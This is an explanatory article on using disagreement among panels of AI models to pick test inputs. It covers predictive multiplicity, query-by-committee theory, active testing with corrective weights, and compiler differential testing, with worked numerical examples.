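# Using Disagreement Between AI Models to Find Rare and Contested Test Inputs

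## What it means for two equally good models to disagree

Disagreement-based testing is a way of choosing test inputs for AI models. An evaluator gives each input to a panel of several models built for the same job and keeps the inputs on which their answers differ. Machine-learning engineers use the idea to decide which examples people should label, software testers use it to find bugs, and experimental psychologists use it to find the stimuli that best distinguish rival models of perception. Evaluators have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping to find rare or controversial requests that ordinary tests miss.

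Evaluators usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed list of inputs with an answer key, and report the share of correct answers as a single score. Two models with the same score are often not interchangeable, even though the score makes them look that way.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a benchmark holds 10,000 questions, and 20 of them concern medicine doses for infants. Model A answers 18 of the 20 correctly and model B answers 2. Each model answers 9,482 of the other 9,980 correctly, so A scores 95.00% overall and B scores 94.84%. The gap of 0.16 points is smaller than the standard error of either score, about 0.22 points, which is roughly how much a score would change if the evaluator drew a different 10,000 questions of the same kind. An evaluator who saw only the two scores could not tell that B's answers about infant doses are dangerous.

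Comparing the answers question by question works better. The models disagree on at least 16 of the 20 dose questions. Suppose they also disagree on 4% of the rest, or about 400 questions. Then about one in 26 of the roughly 416 disagreements concerns infants' doses, compared with one in 500 questions in a random sample of the benchmark. Someone would still have to read through the disagreements, 96% of which concern something else.

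Real language models disagree more often than this. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) used existing answers to count how often each pair of models chose different options on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Pairs with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16–66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16–38% on MMLU-Pro and 17–32% on GPQA.

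The choice of model can also change the result of a study. Yang and Wang had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. All eight sets of grades showed a benefit, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human graders. In a second reanalysis, of Russian state television news, two of the eight models reversed the original finding.

Because the benchmark runs used fixed prompts and deterministic decoding (the model always outputs its most probable next word), Yang and Wang conclude that the conflicts are not random noise. This setup rules out chance in the choice of words, but a different wording of the same questions might still have produced a different set of conflicts.

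### Many models, one error rate

Statisticians knew well before chatbots that equally good models can disagree. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of one incident. His simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 such sets, and generally many of them fit the data within 1% of the best. Breiman worried mainly about explanation, because these near-equal models differ on which variables matter.

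Later researchers gave the effect a definite boundary. Take a reference model and a margin ε, and collect every model of the chosen family H whose error is at most the reference model's error plus ε. The result is the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = { h in H : error(h) ≤ error(h_ref) + ε }

In an example from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), ε = 0.01, so the set contains every model within 1% of the best model's accuracy. The reference model varies between papers. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses a model fixed in advance, independently of the data sample, while *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) normally uses the model that fits the sample best.

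Two members of a Rashomon set may still agree on every single case. When they don't, the problem exhibits predictive multiplicity: several models with nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions on individual inputs. The term comes from Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, who also proposed two measures of it. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if a developer replaced the reference model with one rival from the set. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one rival. (As a metric, the word has nothing to do with unclear wording.)

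Marx and colleagues' best-known figures come from 5,380 records in COMPAS, a US criminal-justice dataset, used here to predict whether a person will be rearrested. The best linear classifier got 32.7% of the training cases wrong. Among classifiers at most one percentage point worse, they found one that changed about 17% of the predictions. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of these classifiers was used.

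A model can reverse many of the best model's predictions with little loss of accuracy because it exchanges one set of errors for another. Marx and colleagues report a rival model with an error of 33.6% that conflicts with the best model on 16.8% of training cases. So switching from the best model to the rival turns right predictions into wrong ones on just under 9% of training cases, and wrong predictions into right ones on just under 8%.

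These are deliberate worst cases. Marx and colleagues used integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to search the whole family of linear classifiers for the competing models that conflict most. When they instead fitted 1,100 regression models in a routine way, varying only the penalty settings, discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity was 10%. An evaluator's panel of whatever models are available resembles the routine approach, so it will probably show only part of the disagreement that good models could produce.

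Severity also depends heavily on the dataset. Across the eight recidivism datasets that Marx and colleagues examined, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, report a milder case from the prisons of Catalonia. They built 78 scoring models of similar accuracy, and two models drawn at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78 models.

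The models could have agreed less. Singh and Castillo derive a lower bound on how often the models in a pool agree, given their average error. Models of this type had an error rate of roughly 35% on their test data. If 78 models each had that error rate and their errors were spread as evenly as possible over the cases, a random pair would agree only about 54% of the time. In Catalonia the models mostly failed on the same people, even though they weighted the risk factors quite differently. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as a rule that adverse indicators may never lower a person's risk score, limited how much the models could disagree.

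The conflicts that did occur clustered near the decision boundary, where a small change in a score can change the answer. In experiments on synthetic data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) found that conflicts were most common for examples both near the boundary and unlike the rest of the data. Conflicts were also more common for minority groups. These findings give some support to the hope that disagreement leads to rare inputs, though only for simple classifiers.

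All of this applies to chatbots only by analogy. Nobody can list every language model that matches a given one on a benchmark. Marx and colleagues also compared linear classifiers fitted to the same records, while the models in a typical panel come from different companies and differ in training data, design and the rules each company sets for its model.

### Putting a number on a split

To rank inputs, an evaluator needs a disagreement score, a number for how much a panel of models disagrees on one input. For example, seven of ten models might help with a request while the other three refuse.

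The most direct score is the share of model pairs that conflict. Ten models form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them contain one model that helped and one that refused, so the score is 21/45, or 46.7%. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists this pairwise average as an existing measure, along with the fraction of models that contradict a chosen reference model.

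Gini impurity is nearly the same as the pairwise figure. If p is the share of models giving one of two answers, Gini impurity is 2p(1−p), here 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. This is the probability that two models drawn at random from the panel disagree when the same model can be drawn twice, so it is slightly lower than the pairwise figure.

Both scores treat answers as either the same or different. When the answers are ratings, the standard deviation also measures how far apart they are. If the seven helpful responses each get a 4 on a five-point scale of helpfulness and the three refusals each get a 1, the standard deviation is 1.37. If the ratings were 3 and 2 instead, the standard deviation would drop to 0.46, but the other two scores would not change.

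| Split of ten models | Conflicting pairs | Gini impurity | Standard deviation (ratings 4 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 20.0% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 7–3 | 46.7% | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| 5–5 | 55.6% | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Reducing answers to yes or no can also hide a real difference. Watson-Daniels and colleagues show two models of nearly equal quality that give identical yes-or-no answers throughout, yet one estimates a particular person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. Any score based on conflicting yes-or-no answers would be zero for that person.

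### What a disagreement proves

Take two models, and assume that every input has exactly one right answer. If their answers to an input differ, they can't both be right. So wherever the models disagree, at least one of them is in error. The share of inputs on which at least one errs cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, because the sum counts each such input at least once. Therefore:

disagreement(1, 2) ≤ error(1) + error(2)

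Two models with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of inputs. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) prove this bound for models with equal error in *Model Multiplicity*. Marx and colleagues prove a version for the Rashomon set, where discrepancy is at most twice the reference model's error, plus ε.

The models reach the ceiling only if they never fail on the same input. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points in four groups of 25. Each of four classifiers gets a different group wrong, so all four are 75% accurate, any two of them differ on 50 points, and no point receives the same answer from all four. A majority vote among them would be right every time. On yes-or-no questions, two models with 95% accuracy would differ on 9.5% of inputs if their errors were independent, and on none if they failed on exactly the same inputs.

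For yes-or-no questions, the disagreement rate exactly equals the sum of the two models' error rates minus twice the share of inputs that both get wrong. If two models are each 95% accurate and disagree on 4% of inputs, then both are wrong on (10 − 4)/2 = 3% of inputs, and comparing their answers cannot reveal those shared errors.

The inequality also lets us use disagreement to find a minimum error rate without an answer key. If two models disagree on 8% of a set of unlabelled questions, their error rates add up to at least 8%, so at least one of them is wrong on 4% or more, though the comparison doesn't show which one.

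The maximum possible disagreement between models falls as they improve. Two models with 99% accuracy can differ on at most 2% of inputs. Black and colleagues also prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor. They add that real models are usually far from that point, and that disagreement can increase within the maximum as models improve. A more flexible type of model may have a lower average error but react more strongly to accidents of training, so two such models can disagree more than two cruder ones did.

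Everything in this argument rests on the assumption of exactly one right answer. Consider this request:

> My father is 84 and has dementia. Every evening he asks where my mother is. She died last year. Should I tell him the truth each time?

One model advises telling the father the truth, because he has a claim to the truth about his own life. Another advises gently changing the subject, because the truth makes him grieve afresh every night. Neither answer contains a factual error. The input is contested because informed people who understand the situation still weigh honesty and the avoidance of suffering differently. Two different answers can both be acceptable, so the disagreement doesn't show that either model made an error.

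Moral questions may have right answers too, and one of the two models may have got this one wrong. The definition of a contested input allows for this. But the evaluator has no agreed way to establish which answer is right, and the disagreement doesn't provide one.

Writing an answer key doesn't help either. If the key gives "tell the truth" as the correct answer, the inequality again holds as arithmetic, but an "error" now means a departure from the key-writer's choice. A similar problem arises with purely statistical labels. The convergence result of Black and colleagues requires one label to be more likely than the other for every input because, as they point out, all predictions are equally good where the labels split 50–50.

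### Where disagreements come from

A 7–3 split can have at least five causes, and the score is the same whichever it is.

When asked "Which is the better name for a grey kitten, Ash or Pebble?", a model with no settled preference might answer Ash in seven runs out of ten. Two answers from this one model will then conflict 42% of the time, which is the Gini impurity of the 7–3 split. This is run-to-run variation, and it includes changes caused by a harmless rewording of the question. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) describes such randomness as inherent in the way language models generate text and criticizes performance measurements for frequently overlooking it.

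The inequality was made for disagreements in which some of the models are simply wrong. For example, the answer to "How many days after 25 February 2100 is 4 March 2100?" is seven, but a model that treats 2100 as a leap year will answer eight. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes two ways such conflicts arise among good conventional classifiers. Some of the models may be biased in one region of the data, or the data may contain an outlier, a case whose label no good model can predict, which can make predictions for nearby cases vary from model to model.

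An unclear label or rule produces disagreement that looks similar. Two models may disagree about whether the customer review "Worth every penny" mentions the price because the instructions don't say whether idioms count. One added sentence in the codebook would end the disagreement. Singh and Castillo had a serious case of this problem. A released prisoner who returns to prison may be serving time for an older crime, so a return is not always a relapse, and they had to refine their labelling rules over several rounds with specialists before the labels matched. Benchmarks have the problem too. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that many scientific items have low "feasibility", probably because of complex contexts or vague problem descriptions, and names GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, as one of the affected datasets. Some of the conflicts that Yang and Wang counted on GPQA may therefore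 be due more to the questions than to the models.

Models can also disagree because they weigh values differently. Suppose a user asks, "My sister has left university and made me promise not to tell our parents, who are still paying her fees. Should I tell them?" Loyalty to the sister is a reason to keep the secret, but fairness to the parents is a reason to tell them. More facts might reduce the disagreement a little, but a clearer question wouldn't.

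The last cause of disagreement lies outside the model. For example, every model in the panel might answer "Which household cleaners must never be mixed? It's for a school safety poster" well, but if one company runs a separate filter that blocks the message first, the evaluator's log will show a refusal. A scoring script can also cause disagreement, for instance if it accepts only a single letter and marks a full sentence as wrong.

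Several of these causes can act on one input, and each needs a different response. Run-to-run variation requires averaging over repeated runs. Errors require a better model, unclear rules need editing, and artefacts require repairs to the test equipment. Only a difference in values requires somebody to decide how the model should behave.

The measurements so far provide little evidence of how common that last case is. Rearrest and return to prison are recorded events, so a conflict over them cannot be a conflict of values, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA are scored on the assumption that each question has one correct option. Methods exist for telling the causes apart, but their reliability varies. Evaluators need them to estimate what percentage of the splits among a panel of good models come from each cause, and what percentage involve contested inputs.

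## Theory: choosing inputs by a committee's disagreement, and measuring with them

The theory of choosing inputs by disagreement grew out of a problem in training models. A hospital may hold a million scans but have money for a radiologist to label only 500. Methods that let the learning program choose those 500 are called active learning. One such method, query by committee, requests labels for the inputs on which models trained on the same data disagree. Under the right conditions, it needs far fewer labels than choosing inputs at random. Evaluators of language models can rely on this guarantee only if those conditions hold in their setting. Estimating a failure rate from a test set chosen by disagreement also requires a correction.

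### Asking only where two rules differ

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed the method for yes-or-no questions in *Query by committee*. They assume that one fixed rule gives the right answer to every input, and that the learner knows the rule's general form but not its details. The rules of that form that fit every label so far make up the version space. It resembles a Rashomon set with no margin for error, since a single mistake on a labelled example excludes a rule.

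In the original method, the learner forms a committee by drawing an even number of rules at random from the version space, then asks for the label of an input that splits the committee in half. With a very large committee, such an input also splits the version space in half, so its label gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed the smallest possible committee, which has two members. The learner works through these steps:

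1. Take an unlabelled input at random.
2. Draw two rules at random from the version space and apply both to the input.
3. If the rules give the same answer, throw the input away without asking for its label.
4. If they differ, ask a person for the label and delete every rule that contradicts it.
5. Stop after a long enough run of discarded inputs.

The learner stops after it discards enough inputs in a row, and the number required depends on the acceptable error. For an error of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, a learner that has already obtained ten labels must discard about 900 in a row.

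The learner filters real inputs instead of generating its own. Freund and colleagues recall an earlier attempt at reading handwriting in which the program constructed its queries, and many of the images it produced contained no recognizable character. Filtering also ties the queries to the inputs that actually occur. Otherwise, if there were two types of input, each with its own unknown threshold, a learner could query only the first type, gain a full bit of information each time, and keep making mistakes on the second.

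### The threshold case, worked through

Seung and colleagues' simplest example is a guessing game. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the right answer is "yes" at or above an unknown threshold and "no" below it. After a few labels, the learner knows that the threshold lies between the highest input labelled "no" and the lowest labelled "yes", an interval called the version space.

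Rescale the interval to run from 0 to 1 and take an input at position u. A random threshold falls below u with probability u and above it with probability 1−u. The two committee members disagree if one threshold falls on each side, which has probability 2u(1−u). Averaged over all positions this comes to 1/3, so the density of positions at which the learner asks for a label is

2u(1−u) ÷ 1/3 = 6u(1−u)

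Queries are therefore most common in the middle and very rare near the ends. The answer leaves an interval of length u with probability u, or one of length 1−u with probability 1−u. The expected remaining length is u² + (1−u)², which equals 1 − 2u(1−u). Averaging this over the density of queries gives

1 − 12 ∫ u²(1−u)² du = 1 − 12/30 = 0.6

So each label shrinks the interval to 60% of its length on average, regardless of the earlier labels. Ten labels reduce it to about 0.6% of its original length. With randomly chosen inputs, the expected length after n labels is 2/(n+2) of the original, so ten labels would leave about 17%. Matching the committee's first ten labels would take roughly 330 random ones, and matching its first 20 would take about 55,000.

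The saving applies only to labels. If the interval has length L, a random input splits the two rules with probability L/3. When L is 0.6%, finding the next query means checking around 500 inputs. Seung and colleagues call this a practical drawback, since the search time is inversely proportional to the remaining error.

For more complicated rules, Freund and colleagues prove the exponential fall by comparing two quantities of information. The total information in the labels of the first m random inputs grows only with the logarithm of m, because a learner that has seen many labels can already predict most of the next ones. Each query yields at least some fixed amount of information on average. Since the queries are drawn from those same m inputs, their number can also grow only logarithmically, and the gaps between them must widen exponentially. A wide gap means that two random rules from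 the version space rarely disagree, which in this setting means that the learner rarely errs. The proof depends on the fixed minimum of information per query, and some kinds of rules have no such minimum. For one family of rules with flat boundaries, Freund and colleagues show that this minimum is at least 0.67 bits, however many dimensions the data have.

Some simple cases offer no such saving. *Active Learning*, a university lecture that uses slides by Sanjoy Dasgupta, places the inputs on a circle and lets each rule cut the circle with a straight line. If the true rule cuts off only a tiny arc, holding a share ε of the inputs, the learner may need about 1/ε labels to find it. A rare fault, such as one that affects one request in a thousand, may be like that arc, with nothing in the neighbouring inputs to show the committee where it is.

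### What the guarantee takes for granted

In query by committee, the rate at which two random rules disagree equals the learner's expected error rate. This is much stronger than the inequality in the previous section, which gave only a minimum for the sum of two models' errors. It holds because the true rule is assumed to be a random member of the version space, so either committee member can stand in for it. The assumption also rules out errors shared by every rule in the version space, since the true rule is one of them and any answer they all give must be right.

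A panel of language models has no such property. Nobody drew the models at random from a set known to contain a perfect one, and they may share much of their training text. Agreement among them is some evidence that they are right, but the theorem gives no way to measure how strong that evidence is.

The theory also needs correct labels. Freund and colleagues restrict their results to concepts that are "deterministic and noiseless". In the threshold game, suppose the true threshold is 0.40 and the first query falls at 0.50. The right label is "yes", but the person labelling it enters "no" by mistake. The learner then deletes every threshold below 0.50, including the true one. All its later queries fall above 0.50, where the right answer is always "yes", so the interval of remaining thresholds shrinks toward 0.50. The surviving rules all agree on the wrong label for inputs between 0.40 and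 0.50, which are a tenth of all inputs. Because the rules agree on those inputs, the committee never queries them.

A learner trained on randomly chosen inputs would recover from this, because it would keep receiving labels for inputs between 0.40 and 0.50 that contradict the wrong label. The committee saves labels by avoiding redundant queries, so it has no extra labels that could reveal an error. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, 20 queries have a 64% chance of returning at least one wrong label.

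The lecture calls active learning "noise-seeking" because the queries soon gather at the boundary between "yes" and "no", where labels are often least reliable. It also describes a more careful algorithm by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, which discards a rule only when its estimated error is clearly worse than that of the best rule. This works, but when the best available rule errs more often than ε, the extra error that the learner will accept, the number of labels needed for the threshold case grows with the square of the ratio of the noise rate to ε. Halving ε then quadruples the number of labels, whereas without noise, halving the error takes only one or two more.

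### Confident opposition and shared doubt

Noisy labels call for a score that is high when models take confident, opposite positions and low when each of them is merely unsure. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived one, known as BALD. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model says "yes" with probability p, the entropy of its answer in bits is

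H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p)

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. For a panel of models with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the individual entropies:

score = H(average of the p's) − average of the H(p)'s

This difference is the mutual information between the unknown label and the right model, or how much we expect the label to reveal about which model is right. Houlsby and colleagues average over every possible setting of a model's parameters, weighting each setting by how plausible it is given the data. A panel of ten models is a rough substitute for that average.

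Take two panels of ten models, each with an average prediction of 50% "yes":

| Panel | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models at 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Five models at 95%, five at 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

A label would not favour any model in the panel where all are at 50%, but it would count heavily against half of the models in the panel split between 95% and 5%. Ranking by the entropy of the average alone would rank the two inputs equally. According to Houlsby and colleagues, learners that use plain entropy in classification can get stuck repeatedly asking about points near the boundary or in regions where the labels are noisy.

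The score requires probabilities, but evaluators often record only one answer from each model. Suppose an evaluator picks ten models at random from one of two large populations. In the first, every model has a 50% chance of answering "yes"; in the second, half of the models have a 95% chance and half have a 5% chance. Either way, each recorded answer has an even chance of being "yes", independently of the rest, so the ten answers follow the same distribution and the evaluator cannot use them to determine which population the models came from. If the evaluator treats each recorded answer as a certainty, every individual entropy becomes 0 and a 5–5 split scores a full bit, whether the models firmly disagree or all answer at random. Asking each model twice would help, since a model at 50% gives two different answers half the time, while a model at 95% or 5% does so about one time in ten.

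Even with exact probabilities, the score still assumes that each question has one true answer. In the earlier case of the father with dementia, if five models recommend telling the truth with 95% probability and the other five with 5%, the score is 0.71 bits. The same split over whether 2100 is a leap year would give the same score. A correct label for the leap-year question shows which models are wrong, but a label for the family's question records what one person would do, and the calculation treats it as proof that half of the panel is wrong.

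The assumption is easier to see in the paper's extension to preferences, where Houlsby and colleagues predict which of two items people will prefer from a single hidden function that gives every item a value, plus random noise. Suppose half of the raters firmly prefer the honest reply to the gentle one and the other half firmly prefer the gentle one. The function that fits best gives the two replies equal value, just as it would if every rater were indifferent. With enough data, all plausible settings of the parameters predict 50%, so the score drops to zero and the learner stops selecting the pair. If p stands for the predicted share of people who would choose an answer, a panel with enough data can therefore score zero on the inputs that divide people most evenly.

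### When the committee preferred questions it could not learn

These selection rules can do badly when their assumptions fail. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compared eight active-learning methods with a random choice of training examples for models that answer questions about pictures. One of the methods was BALD, with a committee made by running a single network several times with different random parts switched off. Across five models and four datasets, the largest of which had a pool of about 900,000 questions, no method reliably beat the random choice, and some did worse.

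To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave each question's correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, this probability stayed low throughout. The selection methods took a large share of these examples early and turned to easier ones only as fewer of them remained.

The researchers then looked at 100 of the hard examples from each of the two large datasets, and all of them fell into a few groups. Some questions required the model to read text in the picture, know something the picture didn't show, or reason in several steps. Others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" for a shelf with several objects on it.

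When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly examples of this kind, the active methods needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing less of the pool helped less. The experiment helps diagnose the problem but doesn't provide a practical fix, because sorting the examples this way requires labels for the entire pool, and active learning is meant to avoid that labeling.

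The experiment is out of date as evidence about today's models. Vision models have since learned to read signs, and a question that was unlearnable in 2021 may now be easy. But the theory's assumption can still fail. Query by committee assumes that some rule in the version space is right, so more labels can settle every disagreement. If no model of the chosen type can read, the committee keeps disagreeing about the words on a wall, and its labeling budget goes to those questions. Even a better model wouldn't help with the shelf question, because several answers are correct and the key accepts only one. The problem there is an unclear label or rule, and the methods selected it along with questions that were too hard.

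This may matter less to an evaluator than to someone training a model. A question the model can't learn to answer wastes a label in training but reveals a real weakness in a test. For this reason, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Active Testing* that training and testing need different scores. Mutual information leaves out irreducible noise because training can't remove it, but that noise still causes errors, which an estimate of the model's error rate has to include. In one of their tests, on small images of clothing, selecting inputs by mutual information gave a worse estimate of the model's error than selecting by entropy.

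### Reading a failure rate off a disagreement set

Suppose an evaluator has a pool of 1,000 inputs and a panel that disagrees on 100 of them. The model under test fails on 30% of those 100 and on 1% of the 900 inputs where the panel agrees. It therefore fails 30 + 9 = 39 times, a true rate of 3.9%. An evaluator who tests only the disagreements will report 30%, nearly eight times the true rate.

Labelling more disagreements doesn't help, because even if the evaluator labelled all 100 and knew the 30% figure exactly, that figure would still describe a different set of inputs. Kossen and colleagues note that picking the inputs about which a model is least certain has the same effect, since these tend to be harder than average. They add that the bias is stronger for overconfident models, so it can also distort a comparison between two models.

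A simple adjustment is to multiply the 30% by the share of inputs in dispute. That gives 3.0%, which is correct as a minimum, but it misses nine failures because it counts every input the committee agrees on as a success.

The bias does not change how the panel's members rank against each other. Two members give the same answers to the 900 agreed inputs, so they fail on the same nine. If one fails on 30 of the 100 disagreements and the other on 20, their overall failure rates are 3.9% and 2.9%. On the disagreements alone, the rates are 30% and 20%, which puts the two members in the right order but exaggerates the gap from one percentage point to ten.

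The ranking can be wrong for a model from outside the panel. Suppose a new model fails on 20% of the disagreements and 3% of the agreed inputs. It looks better on the disagreement set than the model that failed on 30%, but over the whole pool it is worse, failing 20 + 27 = 47 times, a rate of 4.7%. An evaluator who builds a test from last year's disagreements and runs next year's models on it faces the same risk.

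### Unequal chances and corrective weights

Active testing still favors inputs the models disagree on, but corrects for that preference. The evaluator gives every input a known chance of selection, higher where a failure seems likely, and then gives less weight to results from inputs that were more likely to be selected.

In the pool of 1,000, give each disagreement five tickets in a lottery and each agreed input one. There are 1,400 tickets, and the disagreements hold 500 of them. About 36% of the draws will be disagreements, and the raw failure rate among the drawn inputs will average 11.4%. Now multiply each result by the chance the input would have had in an equal lottery, divided by its actual chance. The weight is 0.28 for a disagreement and 1.4 for an agreed input. The expected result is

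(500/1400 × 30% × 0.28) + (900/1400 × 1% × 1.4) = 3.0% + 0.9% = 3.9%

This version allows the lottery to draw the same input twice. Kossen and colleagues use a formula, which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth had developed for training, that avoids paying for the same label again. If N is the size of the pool, M the number of labels and q the chance that the m-th choice had at the moment of selection, the weight for that choice is

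v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1 ]

If all the remaining inputs are equally likely to be chosen, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1, as in an ordinary random sample. The weights are also 1 when M equals N, because the evaluator has then labelled the whole pool and no correction is needed.

Weighting cannot correct a test that draws only inputs on which the models disagree, because the inputs they agree on have zero chance of selection and the formula divides by that chance. Kossen and colleagues give every input some minimum chance of selection, which also keeps the weights from growing without limit.

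The ideal chance of selecting an input is proportional to the tested model's loss on it. If the evaluator knew those losses in advance, a single label would give the exact answer. In practice, a second model, the surrogate, predicts the label, and an input gets a high chance of selection when the surrogate's predictions indicate that the tested model is likely to be wrong. Selection therefore depends largely on disagreement between the two models.

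The surrogate has to make different mistakes from the model under test. In a test of one image classifier, Kossen and colleagues found that selecting inputs by the classifier's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling. A random forest, which is a different type of model and takes less compute, gave the best estimates. In a separate experiment, five small networks made a better surrogate than one large one. With good surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one.

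### Active testing on language models

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for large models. Their surrogate is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. They tested it on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and on multiple-choice questions. The error of the estimate was typically 25–50% lower than with the same number of labels on randomly chosen inputs. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target ten times its size. The targets were Llama 2 and a small Gemma 3 model, which are weak by current standards, so the size of the error reduction may not carry over to stronger models.

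The method did poorly in one case, on the film reviews with the larger Llama 2 model as the target and a surrogate of the same size. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest target loss had the wrong label. After they removed the reviews with high losses, the method worked again. The weights probably made the problem worse. When both models are confident and right, the input has a small chance of selection and a large weight, so a wrong label turns it into a large and heavily weighted "failure".

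The benchmarks in that work have short answers from a fixed list. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the models write free text, from which a program extracted the final answer. They found that neither of two adapted versions of the weighted method beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights: if the surrogate is confident where the target is uncertain, the few such inputs that enter the sample can dominate the estimate. In the lottery example, if each disagreement had 50 tickets instead of five, an agreed input would carry a weight of 5.9. A single failure on an agreed input in a sample of 100 would then add 5.9 percentage points to an estimate whose true value is 3.9%.

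Liu and colleagues instead divide the pool into groups, draw inputs at random within each group and weight each group's failure rate by its share of the pool. For the two groups in the example, this gives 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator divides the labels among the groups, as long as every group gets at least one. The best division, called Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Nobody knows that standard deviation beforehand, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from how consistently a surrogate answers the same input in ten runs. They therefore use one model's variation between runs, but the same arithmetic works for groups based on a panel's disagreement.

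They also add a constant of 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5 for a pass-or-fail result. The rule can therefore give an uncertain group at most two-thirds more weight than another group of the same size. The table shows the rule applied to the pool of 1,000, assuming that the surrogate gives its most common answer half the time on disputed inputs and every time on agreed ones.

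| Use of 100 labels | On disagreements | On agreed inputs | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 10 | about 90 | 3.9% | 1.8 points |
| Groups in proportion to size | 10 | 90 | 3.9% | 1.6 points |
| Rule of Liu and colleagues | 16 | 84 | 3.9% | 1.4 points |
| Neyman allocation | 34 | 66 | 3.9% | 1.2 points |
| Disagreements only | 100 | 0 | 30% | 0 |

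A plain random sample would need about 196 labels to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 100. Liu and colleagues found smaller gains in practice, using recent Qwen and GPT models on benchmarks that included MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They cut the average squared error by up to 28% and saved 22.9% of the labels on average.

An unbiased estimate can still mislead in a single run. If 66 of the 900 agreed inputs are labeled, there is about an even chance that the sample includes none of the nine failures among them. The estimate is then around 3.0%, because it counts no failures among the agreed inputs. Each failure that does turn up adds about 1.4 percentage points.

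All of these methods need someone to decide whether an answer is a failure, which is a problem for contested inputs. The evaluator can instead ask reviewers whether an input is contested, because the arithmetic works for any yes-or-no property of an input. If reviewers judged 20 of the 100 disagreements and 18 of the 900 agreed inputs to be contested, the rate for the pool would be 3.8%. Reviewing only the disagreements would give a rate of 20% and miss nearly half of the contested inputs.

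## Automated search: differential testing and maximum discrepancy competitions

So far, the evaluator has only chosen inputs from an existing pool. Good models may rarely disagree on ordinary inputs. Software testers had this problem with compilers and solved it by having a program write the tests. Researchers have since adapted the idea to image classifiers, models of human vision and chatbots.

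### Compilers and undefined programs

Differential testing looks for faults in software without requiring the tester to know the correct output in advance. William McKeeman described the method in a 1998 article, *Differential Testing for Software*. To test compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run, the tester compiles the same program with several of them, runs the results, and treats a difference in output as a possible fault. Nobody has to work out what each test program should print, which is slow for one long program and impossible for thousands of random ones. If two compilers make a program print 7 and a third makes it print 9, the third is probably at fault, though the majority can be wrong.

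A difference isn't always a fault, because the standard for the programming language C leaves the meaning of some programs undefined. Suppose x holds the largest whole number its type can store, and the program tests whether x + 1 is greater than x. One compiler may do the addition, let the result wrap around to a large negative number and give the result "no". Another may assume that overflow never happens, so x + 1 is always greater than x, and give the result "yes" without doing the addition. Both comply with the standard, which allows any result here.

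A tool that generated C programs carelessly would produce many cases like this, and its users would waste time on differences that no compiler developer has to fix. Csmith, a random C program generator that Xuejun Yang and colleagues presented in 2011, avoids programs whose meaning the standard leaves open, for instance by putting checks around risky arithmetic. A difference then proves that at least one compiler is wrong. The same argument links disagreement to error in classifiers. Its main assumption is that each input has one right output, and Csmith's design guarantees this for the programs it generates.

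A model specification, the developer's written statement of how its model should behave, has roughly the role of the C standard. Contested requests resemble the undefined programs because they too allow more than one acceptable answer. Compiler testers exclude those programs, whereas an evaluator looking for contested requests wants to keep only the contested ones. This comparison is an inference from compiler research, which did not set out to test it.

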